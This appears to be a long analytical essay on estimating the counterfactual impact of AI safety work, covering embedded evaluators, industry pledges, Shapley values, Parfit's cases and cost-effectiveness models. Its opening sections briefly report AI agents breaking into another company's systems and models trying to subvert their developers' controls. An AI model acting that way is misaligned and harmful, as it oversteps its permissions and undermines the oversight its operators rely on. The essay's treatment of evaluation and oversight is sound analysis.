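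Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this difference is large. Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release, and Apollo says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in saying so because it does this kind of work, but its argument is sound for any danger that appears while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

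METR's bargaining or the press attention, rather than the pledge, may also have won some of the publication rights. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and one of its sources said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. METR published its own proposed terms the day before the announcement.

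The White House accord came after the pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) lists executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method.

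The accord probably added little for Anthropic, which had already promised something more demanding. It could add more at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which the two September pledges don't cover. A good test would be whether those four hire new evaluators, and how much access they give them. If they only relabel existing contracts, the accord has codified what companies were already doing. It could still matter later, because the signatories left open the possibility that governments would turn its measures into law. A future campaign for such a law would then have a higher baseline and a smaller Δp.

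All these commitments also draw on the same few evaluators. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months. If those six would otherwise have examined another company's models, OpenAI's programme moved 24 person-months of scrutiny from that company to OpenAI. The Illinois duty will add to demand for auditors when it begins. If the number of auditors doesn't grow, some of the required audits will replace deeper voluntary work, even at companies that would have liked to continue both.

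### Why OpenAI let evaluators in

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. At least five events could have led to this: the Hugging Face break-in in July, Altman's pledge on 12 September, the accord on 29 September, Anthropic's agreement with METR on 15 October, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November.

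The lawsuit is the easiest to deal with. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued in the same week as the announcement and its attorney general cited 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But OpenAI had been negotiating with evaluators since at least mid-October, and Transluce, one of the four firms, published its terms on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A lawsuit filed that month can't have started the process, though it might have affected the date of the announcement, or OpenAI might have expected it for some time.

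OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the accord. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, which is more than OpenAI said. A company has good reason to mention an agreement with the president whether or not the agreement changed its plans, so the mention is weak evidence that the accord changed OpenAI's.

OpenAI's omissions are slightly more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and argues that the programme doesn't meet it. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI gives each organisation the access its assessment needs, and the pilots last only four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish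 it independently. If the pledge had determined the design, we would expect broader access. The programme looks more like what the accord calls for, which is some independent evaluation on terms the company can negotiate.

The programme might have happened without the accord. The subject of the assessments suggests that they were a response to the break-in. OpenAI asked the evaluators to focus on models during training and internal use, and Apollo will check whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls. Months of bad publicity about agents that had attacked another company would explain that focus without any pledge or accord. OpenAI also had years of experience with outside evaluators and had worked with Apollo before.

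The break-in helped to bring about the pledges and the accord, so credit can't simply be split between them. Amodei cited the break-in in his essay, and the accord includes a request that companies make sure their models don't hack into systems unintentionally. Most plausibly, the break-in made some form of outside assessment likely, and the later commitments affected how soon it came and how deep it went. If so, an advocate who worked on the accord could claim credit for bringing the assessment forward by some months and perhaps for some of the access, but not for OpenAI having outside assessment at all.

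If a draft agreement from August already contained the same terms, the pledge and the accord added almost nothing. They deserve much more credit if OpenAI rejected a similar proposal in August and then accepted it in October. Evaluators who negotiated with the company probably know which is closer to the truth.

### When rivals don't hold back

A company can reduce risk by holding back without being told to, but its rivals may undo some of the benefit. Suppose the critical date depends on whichever company first builds a sufficiently dangerous system. The leader stops training for three months, and its nearest rival is one month behind and carries on at the same speed. The rival takes the lead after a month, so the critical date moves back by one month instead of three:

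delay to the critical date = the shorter of the pause and the lead

For the claimed three-month delay, k is therefore one third. If the company in second place pauses, k is zero. If every company pauses for three months, the date moves back by the full three months. This is the main argument for the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democratic countries coordinate to limit the pace of progress. He notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

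The formula treats rivals' speed as fixed. Rivals might speed up if they gain customers and staff from the pause, or slow down if they no longer have to chase the leader. The effect also depends on what the company stops doing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release may prevent misuse, but if research continues, capabilities still advance inside the company.

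A pause can still be worthwhile when rivals offset the delay, because the company can use the time to make its own models safer. If half of the expected benefit comes from that safety work and half from delaying the frontier, k in the example is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.67. The benefit from the safety work could also shrink if a less careful rival wins so many customers during the pause that the safer models are used less.

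Companies sometimes cite what they gave up through restraint as evidence that the restraint worked. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. This is good evidence that the company was sincere, but much weaker evidence that it reduced risk, since customers who didn't buy from Anthropic could buy from somebody else.

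Amodei's larger argument is that restraint spreads through what he calls a Race to the Top, in which other companies adopt a leader's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This kind of imitation is leverage in the terms used here. If a practice cuts risk by 1 percentage point at Anthropic and imitation cuts it by another 0.5 points elsewhere, an estimate that counts only the first reduction has a k of 1.5.

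In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but suspects that candidates may name a practice partly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, although he thinks the effects are usually good. He mainly objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence, and that the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low.

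Embedded evaluators offer a recent test of the Race to the Top. Anthropic made its pledge, Altman promised to match it, and two months later OpenAI let in evaluators with less access. Anthropic's example appears to have moved OpenAI part of the way, but Altman also said that pacing AI development had been a major topic inside OpenAI in the preceding weeks, so OpenAI may already have been moving in that direction. The speed of his reply is consistent with both explanations. A rival adopting a practice it had rejected, without pressure from a scandal, would be stronger evidence.

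Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top involves a tension, because it works better for the company in the lead, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that it still works to some extent from behind. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a leading Anthropic lowers risk by 3 percentage points through its example and raises it by 2 by speeding up its rivals, for a net reduction of 1 point. In second place, its example might lower risk by only 2 points, but acceleration might add only 0.5, for a net reduction of 1.5. Anthropic would then do more good from second place. If its example lowered risk by only 1 point from there, the net reduction would be 0.5, and it would do more good in the lead.

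## Dividing credit when several actors are needed

Counterfactual impacts can add up to more than a group achieved, as in the earlier example of four organisations that were each necessary to pass one AI law. Suppose a method for monitoring AI models lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, and that it needs a funder, a researcher and a company to deploy it. Because all three are necessary, each has a counterfactual impact of 0.6 percentage points, and the three impacts sum to 1.8.

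If two funders back a project and either one's money would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, like the two laboratories that were about to publish the same method. This is *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each enough to produce the outcome.

A single extra vote can change how much counterfactual credit each voter gets. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debate won by two judges' votes to one. The winner and the two judges who voted for them are each counterfactually responsible for the whole victory. If the third judge had agreed, no single judge's vote would have changed the result.

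Double counting can make a bad project look good to all its funders. Suppose the $100 million programme described earlier is one of three necessary parts, each costing $100 million and paid for by a different funder. If the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, the finished project is worth $200 million. Each funder compares the full $200 million with its own $100 million and goes ahead, so together they spend $300 million. The probability of catastrophe would have to be 3 percent for the whole project to break even, but each funder thinks 1 percent is enough.

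But if two of the payers have already spent their money, the third should pay, because its $100 million now buys $200 million of benefit. Much of the dispute about credit comes from confusing the choice facing a group that is still deciding with the choice facing the last person to decide.

### Parfit's rescuers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined such cases and argued against the view that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise a lift and save them. Suppose four others are ready to stand on it, and you could either join them or save ten people elsewhere on your own. Philosophy Now calculates that the share-of-the-total view credits you with 20 lives for joining. The view therefore favors joining, even though the other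 four would save the miners without you and the ten would die. If the lift instead needs you and three others, and you could save 50 people elsewhere, your share is only 25 lives. The view then favors leaving, and the hundred miners drown.

Parfit also imagined two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shot made the victim worse off, because the other would have killed them anyway. In 1984 he concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act by itself harms nobody. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports an objection from Eggleston, who thought this committed Parfit to saying that mere participation matters morally. That would conflict with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view.

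By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) says that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. It is enough for each person to ask what they have reason to expect from their own act. A gunman who expects to kill acts wrongly, whatever someone else does at the same moment. If two gunmen agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing.

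If two AI companies each release a dangerous model, certain that the other is about to do the same, each release might add no harm by the time it happens. But if one company's earlier announcement made the other's release more likely, that announcement increased the expected harm.

The draft also compares a group's options to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. On a "lower peak", anyone who moves alone makes things worse, but everyone could do better by moving together. The three payers at a 2 percent risk are on a lower peak. If one of them pulls out, that saves $100 million and destroys $200 million of value, but if all three pull out, they save $300 million. In a "flat valley", moving alone changes nothing, so anyone can try for the better outcome at no cost. If trying has even a small cost, the flat valley becomes a lower peak.

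### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a total so that the parts add up. Imagine the actors joining one at a time, credit each with whatever the total rises by when it joins, and average over every possible order. Let v(S) be what a group S would achieve by itself, and n the number of actors. Then actor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

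For example, suppose a researcher needs money from either of two funders. There are six possible orders. In two of them the researcher comes first, and whichever funder comes next completes the project. In the other four, at least one funder is already waiting, and the researcher completes it. The researcher therefore gets 4/6 of the value and each funder gets 1/6. The three cases compare as follows for a project worth 6 units:

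| Who is needed | Counterfactual impacts | Their sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, researcher and company | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Either of two funders | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Researcher and either of two funders | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 4, 1, 1 |

In the last row, the counterfactual impacts happen to sum to the total, but the two funders still can't use them to decide jointly whether to stay. Each funder's impact is zero, and if both conclude that they can leave, the project loses all its money.

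The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has four properties: the shares sum to the total, actors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares, an actor who would never add anything gets nothing, and each actor's share for two projects taken together equals the sum of its shares for each. *Shapley values an introductory example* applies the rule to three card players whose combined hand is worth 300 points, and suggests using the result to divide their winnings. The rule suits this use because the players can't pay out more than they won. The same limit applies when dividing a prize for AI safety research among its contributors.

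But the rule still requires forecasting a baseline. It needs a value for every group that could have formed, which means eight groups for three actors (counting the empty one) and 1,024 for ten. Most of those groups never existed, so somebody has to guess what each would have done.

The result also depends on who counts as a single actor, so an organisation could raise its share of the credit by splitting itself in two. If the company in the first row counts as three necessary actors (its safety team, its lawyers and its executives), the funder's share falls from a third to a fifth, although the project is unchanged. *Shapley values* gives an example in which a charity's reminders persuade another 500,000 people to get vaccinated at a government's clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary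 agencies.

### Sempere's case for choosing by Shapley value

In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere argued that people should use the rule to decide what to do as well as to assign credit. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units, while each of two small projects costs $1,000 and produces 10. If both give to the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If each funds a small project instead, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, but the total is 20 units rather than 15. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to the better outcome.

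The rule also settles competing claims of leverage, where each funder takes credit for drawing in the other's money. Suppose a charity commits $1 million to bed nets, and this leads a foundation to add $400,000 that would otherwise have done half as much good. The charity's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million of nets and the foundation's is worth $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, but together they bought only $1.4 million of nets. They achieve $200,000 more by cooperating than they would have separately. The Shapley value splits that gain equally, so the charity is credited with $1.1 million and the foundation with $300,000. The AI company and the foundation that each claimed to have drawn in the other's half of a computing cluster could divide the credit this way.

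In hiring, the rule gives most of the credit to whoever is scarce. If one organisation has one post to fill and *n* equally good applicants would otherwise be idle, the organisation's share is n/(n + 1). With two applicants, it gets two thirds and each applicant gets a sixth, as with the researcher and the two funders. With seven, it gets 87.5 percent. Sempere gives 85.7 percent for seven, which is the figure for six. When there are two or more applicants, each one's counterfactual impact is zero.

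Sempere also applies the rule to harm. Suppose ten people each replicate a dangerous model and release it, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units. That seems a sensible way to divide blame, but someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how likely it is that nobody else will. If each of the other nine has an independent 20 percent chance of releasing it, the chance that none of them does is 13 percent, so her release adds 1.3 million units of expected damage. If each has a 5 percent chance, it adds 6.3 million.

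### Manheim and the three vaccines

David Manheim argued in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that effective altruists, by counting only their counterfactual impact, had come to treat other funders as rivals whose money should be spent before their own. A donor who says that $5,000 saved a life also ignores the health officials who collected the malaria data, the local partners who handed out the nets and the families who use them.

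In Manheim's main example, three teams try to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed. Those three chances sum to 37.5 percent, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. He worried that if a working vaccine were worth only three times what each team costs, every team would look like a bad investment and funders would pay for none of them.

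A commenter replied that 12.5 percent is correct for a team that knows the other two will try. If the others drop out, the team's chance of making the difference rises to 50 percent, and it should go ahead. The Shapley value does worse here. It gives each team about 29 percent, a third of the 87.5 percent. Success is worth three times one team's cost, so that share is worth 0.875 of what the team would spend. All three teams would decline, although one team working alone has an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

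The same commenter gave a case in which the rule recommends too much work. A vaccine is worth 8 units, and each team trying to develop it costs 2. The expected surplus is 2 units with one or two teams, but only 1 with three. Each of the three teams then has a positive Shapley value, a third of a unit, so under the rule all three join. But if two teams are already at work, a third adds only 1 unit of expected value, half its cost, so it should stay out. Teams with the same goals could talk and agree on how many should try.

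Another commenter pointed out that vaccines that looked interchangeable may not have been, because many Americans would have refused a Chinese one. Likewise, two evaluators who run identical tests on AI models might both be needed if American companies trust only one of them and Chinese companies trust only the other.

In the comments, Manheim eventually conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the essay. He did not accept that the solution was simply to model counterfactuals better, which he said amounted to telling people to get the correct answer. He has a point, because the difficulty is in predicting what other people will do, but calculating Shapley values requires predictions about even more groups of people.

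### Credit for adding nothing

Suppose a foundation has already paid for a project in full, and a second foundation offers the same amount. If the second foundation applies the rule to both funders as though neither had paid, it gets half the credit even though its offer adds nothing. One of Manheim's commenters warned that people maximising their own Shapley values could do fully redundant work for the credit.

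The rule can also stop someone from finishing a project. If Bob has already given his $1,000 to the large project, Alice's money would add 15 units there but only 10 at a small project. Her Shapley value is still 7.5 for the large project and 10 for the small one, so if she follows the rule she funds the small one, and 5 units are lost. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore proposed applying the rule only to people whose decisions are still "live". Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only live actor, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

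Manheim agreed with this but doubted that large funders ever decide last. They give every year, and others adjust to what they did before. If Alice always completes half-funded projects, Bob can start whichever one he likes best and leave her to finish it. This reverses the problem of funders who wait for each other, because Bob gains by giving first. Alice may be right to let one project fail so that Bob stops doing this. Counterfactual reasoning can still support that choice if she includes the effect on his later gifts.

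Defenders can also repair the rule by counting what each person could do elsewhere. If Parfit's rescue needs four people and has no spare, a rescuer who could save 50 people alone has a Shapley value of 62.5 lives if she joins the others and 50 if she doesn't. With a spare rescuer and ten lives to save elsewhere, the values are 26 if she joins and 28 if she goes elsewhere. The repaired rule gives the right answer both times because her choice changes only what the whole group achieves, and her share rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in that total. Comparing the totals directly (100 lives against 50 in the first case, and 100 against 110 in the second) gives the same answers with less work.

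### Expected contribution

Someone who has to decide before knowing what others will do can estimate the probability that her contribution will be *pivotal*, meaning that the result will happen if she contributes and not otherwise. If there is a probability q that another funder would pay for a project worth V, her expected contribution from funding it is (1 − q)V. She should add the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves, as in the displacement formula. If she is one of three necessary actors, and the other two will do their parts with independent probabilities r and c, her expected contribution is r × c × V. If a project needs a researcher, who will take part with probability r, and money from either of two funders, each funder's expected contribution is r(1 − q)V.

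A choice made this way may look wrong afterwards. In a case from Parfit's draft, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in A, closing another saves all ten if they are in B, and closing a third saves nine in either case. The rescuer should close the third, although she is certain that one of the others would save more. Likewise, if a funder pays because there is a 40 percent chance that nobody else will, and a second funder then turns up, the first has not made a mistake.

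Expected contribution also deals with the case of Alice and Bob. If Alice thinks Bob will choose the large project with probability p, the expected total is 15p + 10(1 − p) if she chooses the large project and 10p + 20(1 − p) if she chooses a small one. She should choose the large project only if p is above two thirds. If she has no idea what he will do, she should choose a small one. Parfit made the same argument about two people who can't communicate. Each should aim for the best outcome, partly because it is the obvious one for both to choose, and because even a one-in-two chance of it is better than the same chance of the second best.

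The Shapley value is a special case of expected contribution. Suppose a funder believes that everyone else has the same probability t of taking part, and she considers every value of t between 0 and 1 equally likely. If all three actors are necessary, she is pivotal with probability t², which averages 1/3. If either of two funders is enough, she is pivotal with probability 1 − t, which averages 1/2. If the work requires a researcher and either of two funders, she is pivotal with probability t(1 − t), which averages 1/6. These averages equal her Shapley values. Someone who chooses by Shapley value is therefore using a forecast that ignores everything she knows about the others.

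With two possible funders and a project worth 6 units, the Shapley value is always 3, but the expected contribution depends on the other funder:

| Chance that the other funder pays | Expected contribution | Value of her alternative | Choice by expected contribution | Choice by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3 | 1 | The alternative | The project |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | The project | The project |
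| 20% | 4.8 | 4 | The project | The alternative |

The two rules disagree whenever the value of the alternative lies between the expected contribution and the Shapley value.

### Results that come all at once

So far each actor's contribution either completed the project or didn't, and everyone knew how many were needed. People campaigning for an AI law rarely know how much work will be enough. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators badly handle such "lumpy" benefits, which arrive all at once when a threshold is reached. Evaluators look at what past donations achieved and assume that the next dollar will do about as much. This works for bed nets, because one more net does roughly as much good as the last, but it fails for lumpy benefits.

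The main example is harmful social customs. Footbinding lasted in China for about a thousand years because a family that gave it up alone damaged its daughter's chances of marriage. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the custom disappeared within a generation. The first families to stop put their daughters at a disadvantage and changed little, while the family that tipped the balance set off the whole change. An evaluator who measured results just before the tipping point would have judged the campaign against footbinding a failure. A safety practice that AI companies avoid because it puts them at a disadvantage could spread in a similar way.

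Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value could in principle handle such cases, but nobody can calculate it without knowing where the tipping point is. They make an exception for projects such as water treatment plants, because engineers can estimate the fixed costs in advance and the plant then produces a steady benefit. A computing cluster for safety researchers is similar in these respects, but a law or an industry norm usually isn't.

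Estimating expected contribution doesn't require knowing the exact threshold. Suppose a campaign will get a law passed once its spending reaches a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 million and $10 million. After it has spent $1 million, the next $100,000 has a 1.1 percent chance of getting the law passed. If the law is worth $100 million, the expected benefit of that $100,000 is $1.1 million. If the campaign reaches $3 million without success, its past return is zero, but the threshold must now lie between $3 million and $10 million, so the next $100,000 has a 1.4 percent chance. The objection therefore rules out extrapolating from past returns, but not estimating expected value.

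But the estimate is only as good as the guessed range. If the threshold could be anywhere up to $100 million, the first of those chances falls from 1.1 to 0.1 percent, and spending the $100,000 only about breaks even. Failure so far is also evidence that no amount of money will work. If the campaign began with a 50 percent chance of being hopeless, that chance has risen to 56 percent by the time it has spent $3 million without success, and the next $100,000 has only a 0.6 percent chance of making it succeed. Past campaigns may be too few or too different to narrow the range much, as Côté and Steuwer say of social customs.

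Côté and Steuwer also warn against treating a lack of measured success as evidence that a programme is ineffective when the measurement would have missed any success. Some donors prefer well-measured programmes because they dislike uncertain odds. Côté and Steuwer consider this preference reasonable but not compulsory, and conclude that evaluators can't rank well-measured programmes against hard-to-measure ones as precisely as they claim to. For AI safety, this is a good reason to give a wide range for k when the goal is a law or a norm, rather than setting k at zero because earlier grants changed nothing or at one because the goal is important.

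A small donor faces a further difficulty if she knows roughly where the threshold is and it is far away. Suppose passing the law requires between $7.5 million and $8.5 million, and the campaign has $3 million. Her $100,000 can't matter unless others give at least $4.4 million more, so her expected contribution depends almost entirely on them. It makes more sense to evaluate the missing $5 million or so as a single grant and ask whether enough donors would join.

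A company takes less risk by pledging to pause if others do than by pausing unconditionally. Suppose risk falls only if three AI companies all pause. The reduction is worth 6 units, and each company loses 1 unit by pausing. A company that values the full reduction, and gives each of the others an independent probability p of pausing, should pause unconditionally only if 6p² is greater than 1, which requires p to be above about 41 percent. If it instead pledges to pause only when the other two do, it loses nothing unless all three pause, so it can sign without expecting a loss, however much it doubts the others. In Parfit's terms, the pledge turns a lower peak, where a company that acts alone makes things worse, into a flat valley, where it does not. This works only if each company can check that the others have paused.

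## A worked estimate from claimed effect to net effect

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and 100 graduates take safety jobs. Their work would cut the probability of catastrophe by a relative 0.01 percent, and avoiding the catastrophe protects $10 trillion. If k is 1, the grant breaks even at a risk of 1 percent, just like the $100 million programme in earlier sections, which is ten times the size. The figures are invented, and three corrections apply:

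1. There is a 40 percent chance that another funder would have paid, and that funder's next choice is half as valuable. As in the earlier displacement example, this leaves 0.8.
2. Half of the graduates would have entered the field anyway, six months later. In the 60-month model those six months are worth 0.19 of a researcher, so the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.595.
3. Employers would have filled 40 percent of the posts equally well without the programme, which leaves 0.6.

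| After correcting for | Researchers left | k so far | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the claimed effect) | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Other funders | 80 | 0.80 | 1.25% |
| Graduates who would have come anyway | 47.6 | 0.48 | 2.1% |
| Posts that employers would have filled | 28.6 | 0.29 | 3.5% |

The cost per additional researcher rises from $100,000 to about $350,000. The order of the corrections changes how large each one looks but not the final k. For example, the second correction removes 32 researchers here but would remove 40 if it came first.

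Multiplying the factors assumes that the other funder's next choice is half as valuable as the programme after both have been corrected. Suppose instead that the next choice has half the programme's *claimed* effect and needs no correction, perhaps because it keeps open a research group that would otherwise close. The programme keeps 0.595 × 0.6, or 0.357, of its claimed effect once we allow for people and posts, so the next choice, at 0.5, is better. The grant's k is then 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.41, and the break-even risk is 2.4 percent.

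The calculation also treats the graduates' later work as free. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the outside assessment mentioned earlier, Holton and Yagudin (2024) point out that this is reasonable if governments or industry pay the new researchers. If safety funders pay, they have less money for other work. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting a researcher costs roughly $80,000 a year. In the 60-month model, the 28.6 additional researchers work a total of about 71 years before the critical date, which costs $5.7 million. If safety funders pay all of that, the break-even risk rises from 3.5 to 5.5 percent.

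### Which guess matters most

None of the inputs is known to within a few percentage points. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Favourable to unfavourable | k | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that another funder would have paid | 40% | 20% to 70% | 0.32 to 0.23 | 3.1% to 4.3% |
| Value of that funder's next choice, relative to the programme | 0.5 | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.34 to 0.23 | 2.9% to 4.4% |
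| Graduates who would have come anyway | 50% | 20% to 90% | 0.40 to 0.13 | 2.5% to 7.7% |
| Months by which the programme speeds them up | 6 | 18 to 2 | 0.36 to 0.26 | 2.8% to 3.9% |
| Posts that employers would have filled equally well | 40% | 20% to 70% | 0.38 to 0.14 | 2.6% to 7.0% |

The share of graduates who would have come anyway affects the result most, followed closely by the share of posts that employers would have filled anyway. The two funding inputs matter much less, because displaced money still does some good. A foundation that puts the risk at 3 percent should make the grant only if fewer than about 38 percent of the graduates would have come anyway.

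The little evidence available suggests that 50 percent is optimistic. Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants in three AI Safety Camps and found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After a closer look, they judged that the camp had plausibly changed the careers of eight of them. If the camp had claimed all 21, 62 percent of its claimed effect would have happened anyway. The corresponding figure for BlueDot's 2022 course, described earlier, is 81 percent. Using these shares in the chain raises the break-even risk to 4.2 percent for the camp and 6 percent for BlueDot.

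The break-even risk is 1.4 percent if every input takes its favourable value and 57 percent if every input takes its unfavourable value, but neither case is likely. If each input is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, k lies between 0.1 and 0.5 roughly 95 percent of the time, which gives a break-even risk of 2 to 10 percent. The average k is 0.26, which gives a break-even risk of 3.8 percent.

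A foundation that is unsure of k should average its possible values, not the break-even risks they imply. If k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average is 0.3 and the grant breaks even at a risk of 3.3 percent. Averaging the two break-even risks of 10 and 2 percent gives 6 percent, which would lead the foundation to refuse grants worth making.

### When the corrections are correlated

So far, the graduates who would have come anyway have been as easy to replace as everyone else. In practice, the most committed applicants may also be the strongest. Suppose employers could have filled 10 percent of the posts held by people who would have come anyway, and 70 percent of the posts held by people who wouldn't. The average is still 40 percent, but the programme now gets most of its credit for the people who are easiest to replace:

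k = 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.9) = 0.19

The break-even risk rises to 5.3 percent. A programme that recruits experienced security engineers from outside the field might have the opposite pattern, since they would not otherwise have joined and few others can do their jobs. Swapping the 10 and 70 percent figures gives a k of 0.38 and a break-even risk of 2.6 percent. A programme could therefore learn a good deal by asking employers separately about graduates who had already planned to enter the field and those who had not.

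Corrections can also move together because they share a cause. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to boom or to stay small. In a boom there is more money, more people want to enter the field, and employers have more candidates:

| | Boom | Small field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another funder would have paid | 80% | 0% |
| Graduates who would have come anyway | 75% | 25% |
| Posts that employers would have filled equally well | 60% | 20% |
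| k | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Each input has the same average as before, but the average k rises from 0.29 to 0.37 and the break-even risk falls to 2.7 percent. The average k rises because the three favourable values multiply each other in a small field, while in a boom k is already so low that a further unfavourable value lowers it only slightly.

But the risk may also be higher in the boom, as in the earlier example with two possible worlds. If catastrophe is four times as likely in the boom, the grant breaks even only when the average risk reaches 4.9 percent. In this example, correlation among the corrections therefore lowers the break-even risk, but correlation between the corrections and the risk raises it by more.

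### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, made probably the fullest published attempt at such an estimate in July 2023, when it released models of several programmes for students and professionals. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures their benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

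Other work counts for more or less than this. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. CAIS considers research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Research done a year later is worth 20 percent less. For each participant, the model adds up a career over 60 years:

QARYs = ∫ hours × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI dt

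The programme's benefit is the difference between the QARYs produced with it and without it. In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who each have a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme, those who become scientists work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without it, they do research that is irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

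That result depends heavily on the baseline. If the same students would have turned to adversarial robustness anyway, two years later, each adds only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 QARYs and the programme produces 2 QARYs per $1 million, so k is 0.03. The simplest example ignores the time discount. With the full discount of 20 percent a year, k rises to 0.36 because the first two years of a career count for much more than the last two, but the absolute benefit falls further, to about 1 QARY per $1 million.

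The full model gives these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: one scientist, funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
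| Comparison: one doctoral student, funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The stipends are estimated to be 72 times as cost-effective as Atlas, mostly because they cost much less per participant. CAIS's intermediate results imply about 110 participants for Atlas and 24 for the stipends, or roughly $80,000 and $2,000 per participant. The stipends are estimated to produce less than twice as much research per participant. The comparison is a little unfair to Atlas, which was mainly a course in rationality and had aims beyond technical safety research. CAIS asked Atlas's organisers for help with the numbers, but they were too busy.

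### Changing the baseline for the funded scientist

One commenter expected far fewer than 84 QARYs from one year of a scientist's work and was puzzled by the figure. CAIS assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 QARYs before discounting and productivity reduce it to 84. Another commenter looked for the assumption of tenfold ability in the published code and couldn't find it.

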